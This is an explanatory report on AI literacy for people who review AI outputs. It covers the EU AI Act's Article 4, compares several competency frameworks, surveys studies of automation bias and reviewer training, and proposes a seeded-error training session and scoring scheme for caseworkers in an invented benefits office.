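The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operated AI for them, such as contractors. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief from the think tank interface, points out that the Act never defined "sufficient".

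The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the new wording. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Suppose a benefits office trains 40 caseworkers, and a test afterwards shows that ten still can't explain what the software's recommendations are based on. Under the old wording, the office would have had to ask whether those ten had a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new wording, it may already have complied by providing suitable training. White & Case concludes that businesses now face less risk when individual employees lack the necessary knowledge. The change may also help by giving employers less reason to avoid testing, since a failed test is now weaker evidence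 that they have broken Article 4.

In choosing these measures, employers must still take into account what their staff already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people they use it on. A general video about chatbots would therefore be weak training for staff who decide housing claims. Bundesnetzagentur recommends finding out who uses which system and for what, designing the training to fit, then recording and evaluating it. Employers don't need certificates or an "AI officer", but the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

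The amendment only postponed the stricter duty towards reviewers of high-risk systems. Velasco and her co-authors describe that duty as still in force, but it does not apply to the benefits tool until December 2027. Before then, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's only requirement for the caseworker's training.

The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf. For example, Article 4 requires an office that uses AI to process claims to support its caseworkers' understanding of the software, but not its claimants' understanding.

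Article 4 now also requires the AI Board, made up of representatives of the EU's member states, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy that take European competence frameworks into account. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, lists DigComp, a framework for the general public, and AILit, a framework for schools, among the reference points. Frameworks written for the public and for schools may therefore influence what employers teach.

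### Three tiers for the workplace

Velasco and colleagues want to replace the vague idea of "sufficient" literacy with three tiers. They argue that employers mostly train people to use AI productively, while the law addresses how systems fail and cause harm. An employee who is very good at writing prompts may still not notice when a model's answer is misleading.

A person's tier depends on how they work with AI, not on their seniority or technical background. The tiers are cumulative, so someone in the highest tier also needs everything required for the other two.

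| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they must understand | Evidence the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, baseline | Everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as invented content, bias and data leaks | A record of awareness training or something equivalent |
| L1, operational | People whose job requires them to use AI | How their systems fail, how to interpret and verify outputs, how to write prompts, when to escalate, and their legal and ethical duties | Records of training on each system, and a written explanation of how it fits the role and its risks |
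| L2, oversight | People assigned to operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions, drift and bias, and when and how to intervene or override | A documented assessment of competence and a written oversight assignment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

In the benefits office, a receptionist who occasionally asks a chatbot to translate a sentence would be in L0. A colleague who must draft letters with the same chatbot every day would be in L1. The caseworker who confirms refusals would be in L2, because software that decides on benefits is high-risk. To apply the tiers, the office would list its AI systems and the people who work with them, assign each person to a tier, train them, record what it did and why, and review the arrangement when systems or roles change.

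The written oversight assignment improves on the Act, which leaves the organisation to decide who the overseer is. The caseworker could cite the assignment when a manager denies that checking is part of the job. The tiers also require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, so a certificate of attendance would be enough for the receptionist but not for the caseworker.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a validated way to measure whether workplace training improves understanding. They cite a 2024 review which found that existing tests were designed for students and the general population. An employer that adopts L2 today would therefore have to write its own assessment, and two employers could certify very different abilities as L2.

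They therefore advise governments not to introduce a certificate yet, because it would make untested courses look rigorous. The UK's free AI Skills Hub already offers short courses assessed against a national benchmark, and people who complete them receive a government-backed digital badge. The government and its industry partners aim to train 10 million workers by 2030. A badge could help someone show a new employer that they know the basics, but it would be weak evidence that they can catch a particular tool's errors. Velasco and colleagues praise the British benchmark as proof that a government standard can work, so they object to the certificate, not to common content.

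A bigger weakness is that the tiers depend on how closely someone works with AI, not on how much they influence its use. A director who never opens the benefits software could be in L0. But if that director sets a two-minute limit per file, the caseworker's L2 training may be wasted. Developers don't fit the tiers well either, although Article 4 applies to providers too.

Velasco and colleagues put the purchase of high-risk tools in L2, recognising that a bad purchase can cause many bad decisions. But they wrote that tier's skills for people who run a system. Being able to spot drift does little to help a buyer decide which error rates to request, or whether the contract should let caseworkers see the calculation behind a recommendation.

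The United States has no similar duty for employers, but its Department of Labor has published a framework with five areas of AI literacy, one of which is evaluating outputs. Workers need to judge whether an output is accurate, complete and appropriate, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). Checking for completeness is useful because omissions are easy to miss.

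### Citizens, workers, professionals and leaders

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed a framework for employers in any sector. The framework launched in May 2024, and its current version, the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2026), is the third and was published in March. The government has used the framework in a £7.5 million scheme that paid half the cost of AI training for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services.

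Innovate UK's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework & Resources* describes the six components of Version 3. The last column of the table shows how an office could use them to define the caseworker's role. These examples are invented and do not come from the framework.

| Component | What it describes | Possible entry for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | How a person interacts with AI in their role | Worker |
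| Duty | A task that comes with that interaction | Check recommended refusals before letters go out |
| Competency | The capability needed for the task | Interpret and question AI outputs |
| Knowledge, skills and behaviours | The parts of the competency | Know that the income limit is monthly, compare it with each month's income, and be willing to disagree with the software |
| Project phase | Where the competency fits in developing and adopting AI | Everyday use after the software's introduction |
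| Proficiency level | How complex the work is and how well the person must do it | Decide ordinary claims alone and escalate unusual ones |

The personas date back to earlier versions of the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*. Innovate UK's guide *What does it mean to be AI ready* (June 2025) names four: AI citizens, AI workers, AI professionals and AI leaders. An OECD summary of the framework as it stood before version 3 defines citizens as members of the public who may deal with organisations that use AI. In the benefits office, the claimant would be a citizen, the caseworker a worker, the supplier's developer a professional and the director a leader.

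The personas include the claimant and the director, whom the interface tiers neglect. But they class both a caseworker who can stop a wrongful refusal and a colleague who uses AI to tidy up emails as workers. An employer who chose courses by persona alone could give them the same training, so the duties and proficiency levels have to include human oversight, as in the example above. An office could use the personas to check that it has left nobody out, and the interface tiers to decide which workers need an assessment.

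### What pupils and teachers learn

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. Separating them makes sense because a student mostly checks answers for their own use, while a teacher who marks essays with software reviews outputs that affect other people.

The OECD and European Commission's AILit framework covers primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026), in an article on its launch, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the May 2025 draft. The final framework, also titled *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), contains 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels,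 with an exercise for each.

The competence closest to a reviewer's work is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". At the basic level, pupils understand why and how to verify an output. For example, they compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the intermediate level, they check outputs against trusted sources. In one exercise, they look up restaurants that an AI tool recommended to tourists in their town to see whether any are closed or invented. At the advanced level, pupils have to justify their decision. They might check several AI-written interpretations of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would include in a report.

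Pupils at the advanced level have to give reasons whether they accept or reject an output, as do caseworkers using the redesigned review screen. The exercises also teach pupils to look for evidence outside the AI's answer instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

This competence leaves out one of the reviewer's options, which is to escalate an output to someone else. That hardly matters in a classroom, where the teacher is present, but a new employee who has learned only to accept, revise or reject may guess in situations where they should ask. The interface tiers fill this gap by requiring people in L1 to know when to escalate.

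Another competence is controlling a whole task. At the intermediate level, pupils compare outputs with the result they wanted and decide whether to redirect the AI or improve the output themselves. They might watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. At the advanced level, they set checkpoints, monitor progress and change who does what if the results are poor. In the exercise for this level, teams use AI to produce a campaign on a local issue, such as food waste, and pause to compare its messages with what the audience needs. This is good preparation for supervising agents, where someone has to decide before the work starts which actions need approval.

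Pupils also learn to decide when not to use AI. According to Rowe, refusing or limiting its use can be a responsible and informed choice in the final version. A framework for reviewers rarely has to cover this decision, because a caseworker usually can't choose whether the office uses the software, but it matters a great deal for the person who buys the software.

One exercise deals with anchoring, although the framework doesn't use the word there. Pupils brainstorm alone before they see the AI's ideas, then discuss how seeing them may affect their originality, confidence or decisions. The experiments described earlier give little evidence that judging first helps people catch more errors. The exercise could still serve the more modest aim of helping pupils notice how a suggestion changes their thinking.

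In 2029, the OECD's PISA survey of 15-year-olds will include an hour-long assessment of media and AI literacy, which should make it clearer whether pupils achieve any of this. AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success* describes a possible task in which students identify media that someone has made or manipulated with AI and explain their reasons. A student could do well at this task and still accept a chatbot's wrong answer, because recognising that AI made something is a different skill from checking whether it is accurate. Students will also have to judge the credibility, bias and purpose of digital content, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

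Some universities mention human review explicitly. The University of Queensland Library lists "the importance of having a human in the loop" as a topic for its students, and the matching capability is using both AI and other approaches, such as prior knowledge and professional judgement, to inform decisions. This is sensible advice for someone writing an essay, but it doesn't cover what a person in the loop needs in order to stop a wrong decision about someone else.

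### What the general public should know

DigComp is the European Commission's framework of digital skills for people of all ages. Its fifth edition, *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), describes 21 competences through 362 statements, 50 of which explicitly mention AI. The statements have four levels. People at the basic level carry out simple tasks, with guidance where they need it, and those at the intermediate level handle well-defined tasks alone. At the two higher levels, they deal with complex or specialised problems and help others.

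A few statements bear directly on judging outputs and keeping people in control:

| Level | What the person should know or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Recognise that AI can generate content but that humans are essential to make it ethical, responsible and suited to the context |
| Intermediate | Recognise that an AI output can be plausible but inaccurate, and that the person using the system is responsible for checking it |
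| Intermediate | Recognise that some AI systems work like a "black box", which makes it hard to explain an output |
| Intermediate | Recognise that people's own biases, as well as the system's, affect how they interpret information |
| Intermediate | Know their main rights under digital laws and how to exercise them |
| Advanced | Distinguish high-risk AI systems from prohibited ones |

Under DigComp, members of the public are expected to recognise that their own biases can distort how they read an output. That expectation is broader than automation bias, but it comes closer to it than most of what the NHS framework expects of Users.

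DigComp's levels create a problem for employers who want to use it as a ready-made course. Velasco and colleagues match their baseline tier to DigComp's basic-level statements that explicitly mention AI, and give evaluating information as an example. In that competence, the only such statement is that it can be hard to distinguish human from AI content. The warning that a plausible output may be wrong appears at the intermediate level. An employer who taught only the basic statements on evaluating information would therefore leave out the fallibility of AI outputs, which Velasco and colleagues want everyone in the baseline tier to know about.

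Many people may also struggle to reach the intermediate level. In 2023, only 56% of adults in the EU had at least basic digital skills, according to an indicator based on DigComp. Cosgrove and Cachia report that 42% of EU workers said in 2024 that they lacked AI skills, while only 15% had taken part in AI training.

Making users responsible for checking AI outputs works well when they choose to ask a chatbot a question and can look up the answer elsewhere. It works less well in an office, where a manager could cite that responsibility after a wrongful refusal and make the caseworker a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

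The statement doesn't apply to the claimant, who isn't using the software. The statement about rights matters more to the claimant. It could help them ask for an explanation or a human review, but DigComp is a voluntary guide and doesn't make anyone responsible for teaching it. Cosgrove and Cachia expect people at the advanced level to help others exercise their digital rights. A welfare adviser could do this for claimants if the adviser knew that software was involved.

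### Six people and one wrong refusal

Suppose the benefits software again averages a seasonal worker's income over a year and recommends refusal. The claimant phones the office, and an employee on the advice line reads the recommendation from the screen. A caseworker must confirm the recommendation before the letter goes out. A procurement officer bought the software, a developer at the supplier maintains it, and a director runs the office.

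The frameworks' instructions are clearest for the two employees closest to the output and much less specific for the people who could prevent the next wrong refusal. A benefits office could adapt Cao and colleagues' health-care framework by making its director responsible for rolling back or turning off a failing tool.

The table combines the AI Act with three competency frameworks (the interface tiers, AILit and DigComp). Its last column lists tasks that none of the three frameworks assigns to anyone, so the office or its supplier should give them to a named person.

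| Role | What the law and frameworks expect | Tasks left unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person: the claimant | Cosgrove and Cachia: know their main digital rights and how to exercise them | Helping the claimant understand the calculation and recognise that it is wrong |
| Everyday user: the advice-line employee | Velasco and colleagues: verify the output and know when to escalate it. OECD / European Union: accept, revise or reject it, with reasons | Answering the escalated question, with a deadline |
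| Assigned reviewer: the caseworker | Velasco and colleagues: recognise malfunctions and bias, and know when and how to override. AI Act, from December 2027: have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Setting a minimum catch rate and a maximum false override rate |
| Buyer: the procurement officer | Velasco and colleagues: have L2 training, because the software is high-risk | Asking for error rates among similar claimants, and testing the software with caseworkers before signing the contract |
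| Developer: the supplier's employee | AI Act, from December 2027: the supplier must design the software so that caseworkers can interpret and override its output. OECD / European Union: future developers learn at school to evaluate AI with test cases and user feedback | Reading caseworkers' reports and correcting the averaging rule |
| Leader: the director | AI Act, from December 2027: the office must assign suitable reviewers, monitor the software and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deciding who can stop the software, giving caseworkers enough time, and finding earlier claimants whom the same rule wrongly refused |

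## Teaching people to review and testing that they can

An office that sets a minimum catch rate for its caseworkers has to teach them to reach it and then test whether they do. Training can change what people know about AI, how confident they feel and what they do when an output is wrong, but these don't always change together. A caseworker could explain automation bias correctly, feel ready to question the software and still confirm the seasonal worker's refusal.

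### Knowledge, confidence and performance

People's knowledge of AI is fairly easy to improve. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared an interactive lesson about AI with static material. On one topic, scores for identifying the problem rose from 37% to 70% with the static material and from 46% to 65% with the interactive lesson, so an office may not need elaborate software to teach the facts. But a quiz doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong answer while working.

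Courses often measure confidence by asking people to rate themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. But the two groups gave themselves almost the same ratings for recognising and resisting persuasion by AI, which is the skill closest to a reviewer's job.

People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They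 apparently noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. Because every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show what effect it had.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong advice misleads doctors who have had substantial training. The 44 physicians they recruited had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically.

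Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left the recommendations unchanged for the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

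Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

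These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were correct. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on those three.

The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because all 44 physicians had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more. Two related trials also lacked an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* studied 60 physicians, and Lahore University of Management Sciences has since completed its trial of warning cues with 72. The trial with planted errors also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't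 show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows an effect of wrong information that isn't specific to automation. A physician who heard the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague might have made the same mistake. The trial can't rule this out because every planted error came from ChatGPT. It would have needed another group that received the same errors under a colleague's name.

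The objection affects what a course should teach, even though a misdiagnosed patient is harmed either way. If wrong information from any source causes the errors, practice in checking any claim against the facts of the case will help more than lessons on the psychology of automation. Software would still deserve special attention, because one faulty system can give the same wrong advice to every doctor in a hospital.

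### Trained and untrained people compared

A warning is the easiest form of training to give. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments comparing people who received a warning with people who did not. Participants sorted images of tissue samples for an invented disease by which of two colours of cell was more numerous. They classified 60 samples with an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it.

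In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Both statements describe the same accuracy, but people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's bias once they worked alone. An office that introduces its software as "90% accurate" could therefore do better by saying that it gets one file in ten wrong.

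In the third experiment, a general warning helped only a little. On samples where the AI's advice was wrong, people working without AI made errors only 4% of the time. People with AI made errors 35% of the time if they had not been warned and 32% if they had, so the warning removed only about a tenth of the errors that the wrong advice had added.

More checking does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those told about possible system errors checked the information behind the recommendations more thoroughly and rated their own decisions higher. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation. Vicente and Matute count the experiment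 among those that have not clearly shown that telling users about errors protects their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues also describe a flight-simulator study with more encouraging results. Participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than both a control group and participants who only received prompts to verify.

Teaching people where a particular system fails, rather than giving them a general warning, has had mixed results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt that taught people the patterns in an AI's mistakes. Their accuracy improved when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. One possible reason is that a language model's errors are too scattered to teach. This can't be the whole explanation, because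 the paper found sizeable groups of questions on which the models it examined failed unusually often. People may also have learned when to distrust the model but been unable to answer the questions themselves, in which case measuring their accuracy would miss what they had learned.

A course can also help some people and harm others, which a trainer who looks only at the class average can miss. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial meant to give people a more accurate view of their own ability. On average, it made no significant difference to how they used AI advice. But people who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, while people who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately.

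Knowing the subject gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?*, the study of tutoring decisions described earlier, tutors were wrong on 66% of questions when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for members of the public. Practice on cases may build this knowledge. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* followed 1,066 medical students who worked through up to 20 simulated patients with automated feedback. As they practised, the students justified their diagnoses better and made fewer wrong ones. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from their other classes.

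Teaching people about human bias has a little support from outside AI. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a study in which final-year medical students who had learned about cognitive biases did better than a comparison group on cases designed to trigger those biases. However, the students were not reviewing confidently worded answers from a machine.

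### Practising on failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared reading that an automated system can fail with watching it fail. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the life-support system's readings themselves.

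The researchers told all participants that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the participants and worked perfectly for the rest. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and failed to report the tenth.

Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid later failed to report another fault, the groups were almost equal, at 22% and 18%. The participants who had only been warned had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training. In a benefits office, however, the first real failure affects a claimant, so it is better for reviewers to experience failures in training first.

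The training had no effect on a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, split almost equally between the groups. Most of them had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong.

An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Participants who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. They learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. Caseworkers who practise only on wrongful refusals may not get better at noticing doubtful claims that the software failed to flag.

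The experiment reported results for only 23 students, none of them experienced at the task. They were tested on the same day they were trained, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Failure practice is still the most promising method in this literature because the difference at the first missed alarm was so large.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes, however, that practice alone can't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results of the spacecraft experiment, which Manzey also co-wrote. Practice with a system that works does not teach people to expect failures, and even practice with failures reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. Organisations should therefore plan for trained reviewers to miss some errors.

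A training session in which most recommendations are wrong could also teach caseworkers to reject good ones. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affect users more strongly than reliable operation does.

### Miller's pyramid and a medical course

Medical schools have long had to distinguish students who can describe how to examine a patient from those who can do it. Many use Miller's pyramid, a model with four levels of competence. The table applies it to a caseworker who reviews recommended refusals.

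| Level | Meaning | What the caseworker does | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Has the basic facts | States that the income limit is monthly and that the software uses a yearly average | Written quiz |
| Knows how | Can apply the facts to a situation | Explains which records to compare when a claimant's income has changed | Written case |
| Shows how | Performs the task in a simulation | Corrects a wrongful refusal in a practice file | Simulation with seeded errors, meaning known wrong outputs placed among the files |
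| Does | Performs the task in real work | Corrects wrongful refusals on an ordinary Tuesday | Observation or checks of live decisions |

Someone can pass at one level and fail at the next. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a course that taught critical evaluation, which is knowledge at the lower levels, but many still made mistakes when they had to demonstrate it.

*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines Miller's pyramid with UNESCO's AI competency framework for students. UNESCO's levels are understanding, applying and creating, which don't distinguish simulated performance from real practice. The paper replaces them with Miller's four levels and adapts the subject areas to medicine. Its six dimensions are patient-centred AI, ethics and transparency, data privacy, technical proficiency, bias and equity, and generative AI. Cai and colleagues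 refined the definitions using feedback from 24 experts in Singapore.

The dimension on generative AI is closest to a reviewer's work. At the lowest level, clinicians recognise the limitations of language models. They then learn to identify risks such as invented content, validate outputs in structured exercises and, at the top level, verify outputs before using them in patient care. These levels are more useful for planning lessons than a single instruction to keep a "critical eye", because the teacher can observe something at each stage.

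The team turned the framework into a five-module course and asked nine educators to rate its 25 elements. In the first round, the educators did not reach agreement on nine elements, including the assessments for all five modules. All 25 passed in the second round, which had a lower standard. The first round required, among other things, that about half the educators give an element full marks. The second required only that more than 80% give it a 4 or 5 out of 5. All five assessments had already met that standard in the first round, so their later approval doesn't show that any doubts were resolved.

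Some assessments also test a lower level than their stated one. At "do", students on the generative AI module design an AI-supported solution as a group project and specify when a person must review it. That may be a good exercise, but it takes place in a classroom, whereas Miller's top level requires evidence of what a clinician does with patients.

Cai and colleagues piloted only module 3, on technical applications, in a one-day workshop in July 2025. The 28 participants were medical students who had volunteered, and 15 answered the survey afterwards. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction 4.0 and their confidence 3.6 on average. Instructors said students were engaged but found some of the machine-learning content difficult.

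The pilot shows that the workshop was practical to run and that those who replied liked it. Nobody tested whether the students could catch a wrong output. The module also taught them to run and adjust models, which few reviewers have to do. Cai and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend tests before and after future courses.

### What the tests measure

Employers won't find a ready-made test of AI literacy suited to reviewers. According to Velasco and colleagues, a 2024 review by Lintner found that researchers had designed the existing tests for students and the general population, and had tested few of them beyond basic validity and none across cultures. A Polish job centre therefore could not assume that a questionnaire developed for American students measures the same thing in its advisers.

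Velasco and colleagues also conclude that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires. That duty became weaker in July 2026, but the finding is still a warning to anyone buying a course, because a provider can promise compliance without knowing whether the course improves people's decisions.

A test for reviewers should use AI outputs known to be right or wrong and report performance on each group separately, because an overall average can hide the harm done by wrong outputs. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students interpreting X-rays became 4.4 percentage points more accurate overall after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points where the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points where it was wrong.

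The number of overrides is no better as a measure, because it doesn't separate justified overrides from mistaken ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Most of these overrides were mistakes, since participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice. They could have been right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

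*EduPanel* (2026) used a better test. It planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct assessments. Their catch rate was similar to that of the participants in the previous study, so both numbers are needed to see that the experts were much better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

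Some learners need to become better at following good advice as well as resisting bad advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured the two problems separately among doctors and medical students diagnosing ear infections. Students were the most easily misled by wrong advice, and also the most likely to keep their own wrong answers when the advice was right. Telling them to be more sceptical would help them resist wrong advice but make them more likely to reject correct advice.

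Finally, the test should score the decision that affects someone, not only the reviewer's opinion of the output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. Those cases would count as correct on a test that scored only the classification.

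### A two-hour session

The evidence supports sessions built on practice with known errors, although nobody has tested the session below. It is for the caseworkers who review housing claims in the invented benefits office, where the income limit is €800 a month.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The trainer explains the income rule, which records the software uses and how often it has been wrong on past files |
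| 10–50 | Caseworkers practise on 12 files, four of them with wrong recommendations, and get feedback after each |
| 50–60 | The group discusses the errors people missed and the correct recommendations they changed |
| 60–65 | Break |
| 65–110 | Caseworkers take a test on 20 new files, eight of them with wrong recommendations, without feedback |
| 110–120 | Each caseworker sees their scores and goes through the files they got wrong |

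For every file, as on the redesigned review screen, the caseworker judges the claim, then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision. During practice, the trainer gives the right answer after the final decision and points to the record that proves it.

The initial judgement mainly makes the scores meaningful, since the experiments described earlier give little evidence that judging first prevents errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), when the AI system's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of what looks like deference to the AI may therefore be people making the same mistake on their own, and an initial judgement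 helps tell the two apart.

The seeded errors should cover each way the software fails, because the spacecraft experiments suggest that people learn to look for the failures they have practised on. They should also include both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, so that nobody can catch them all by approving everyone.

| Practice file | Recommendation | Right answer | What the caseworker has to notice |
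|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal worker with no income for eight months | Refuse: €12,000 ÷ 12 = €1,000 | Approve | The limit applies to monthly income, which is now zero |
| Claimant who started a job at €2,400 a month three months ago and had no income before | Approve: €7,200 ÷ 12 = €600 | Refuse | The same average now hides an income above the limit |
| Claimant who lost a job last week | Refuse: €1,100 a month in the tax records | Approve | A letter from the employer is newer than the records |
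| Claimant with two income records that disagree | Approve: €650 a month, with no warning | Refuse | Recent payslips show €950, and the software should have raised a warning |
| Seasonal worker still earning €3,000 a month | Refuse: €12,000 ÷ 12 = €1,000 | Refuse | The file resembles the wrongful refusal, but the recommendation is correct |

The last file is as important as the others because, without correct recommendations that look suspicious, caseworkers could learn to override any recommendation that involves a seasonal job. The test could use two new files for each of the four kinds of error and 12 with correct recommendations, several of which resemble the errors.

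The best material is the software's real mistakes, with claimants' personal details removed. If there are too few, the trainer can write more. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that made a chatbot's answers fluent but wrong only while pupils' instructions to it were poor, without telling them. That suits a lesson on writing instructions, but it would give reviewers the false idea that a well-configured system stops making mistakes. Caseworkers should encounter errors throughout their training session, however well they are doing.

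Junior clinicians could follow the same timetable with different material. The physicians in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes per case, and at that pace the 85 minutes of practice and testing would cover fewer than seven cases. Shorter tasks are better, such as checking one paragraph of an AI-drafted discharge summary against the patient's notes. Errors could include an invented dose, a missing allergy and a test result from the wrong date. The score should depend on what the clinician would then prescribe or order.

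### Reading the scores

The catch rate and the false override rate come from the final decisions. Comparing those decisions with the initial judgements helps to explain both rates. Suppose four caseworkers take the test, in which the software alone gets 12 of the 20 files right.

| Caseworker | Right at first, where the software was wrong (of 8) | Errors caught in the end (of 8) | Correct outputs changed (of 12) | Files right in the end (of 20) | What to do next |
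|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 13 | Practise on correct outputs that look suspicious |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1 | 17 | Begin live work with a colleague checking some decisions |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0 | 14 | Practise defending a well-founded answer |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 | Learn the income rules before any more training on AI |

Caseworkers C and D each caught two errors, or 25%, but they missed the rest for different reasons. C knew the right answer six times but abandoned it four of those times after seeing the recommendation. D seldom knew the right answer, so a lesson on automation bias would not help D much. Caseworker A had the highest catch rate, 88%, but also changed half of the correct recommendations.

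If a reviewer sends a wrong recommendation to a specialist and gives a good reason for escalating it, that should count as catching the error, because the claimant is protected. Escalating a correct recommendation is not a wrong override, but it takes up the specialist's time. Escalated files therefore need their own column, since someone who escalated all 20 files would otherwise get a perfect score.

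A score from one session is a rough estimate. If a caseworker catches six of eight errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 97%. One session can reveal a serious weakness but can't reliably rank two competent people. If the caseworker catches 30 of 40 errors over five sessions with different files, the interval narrows to about 59% to 87%.

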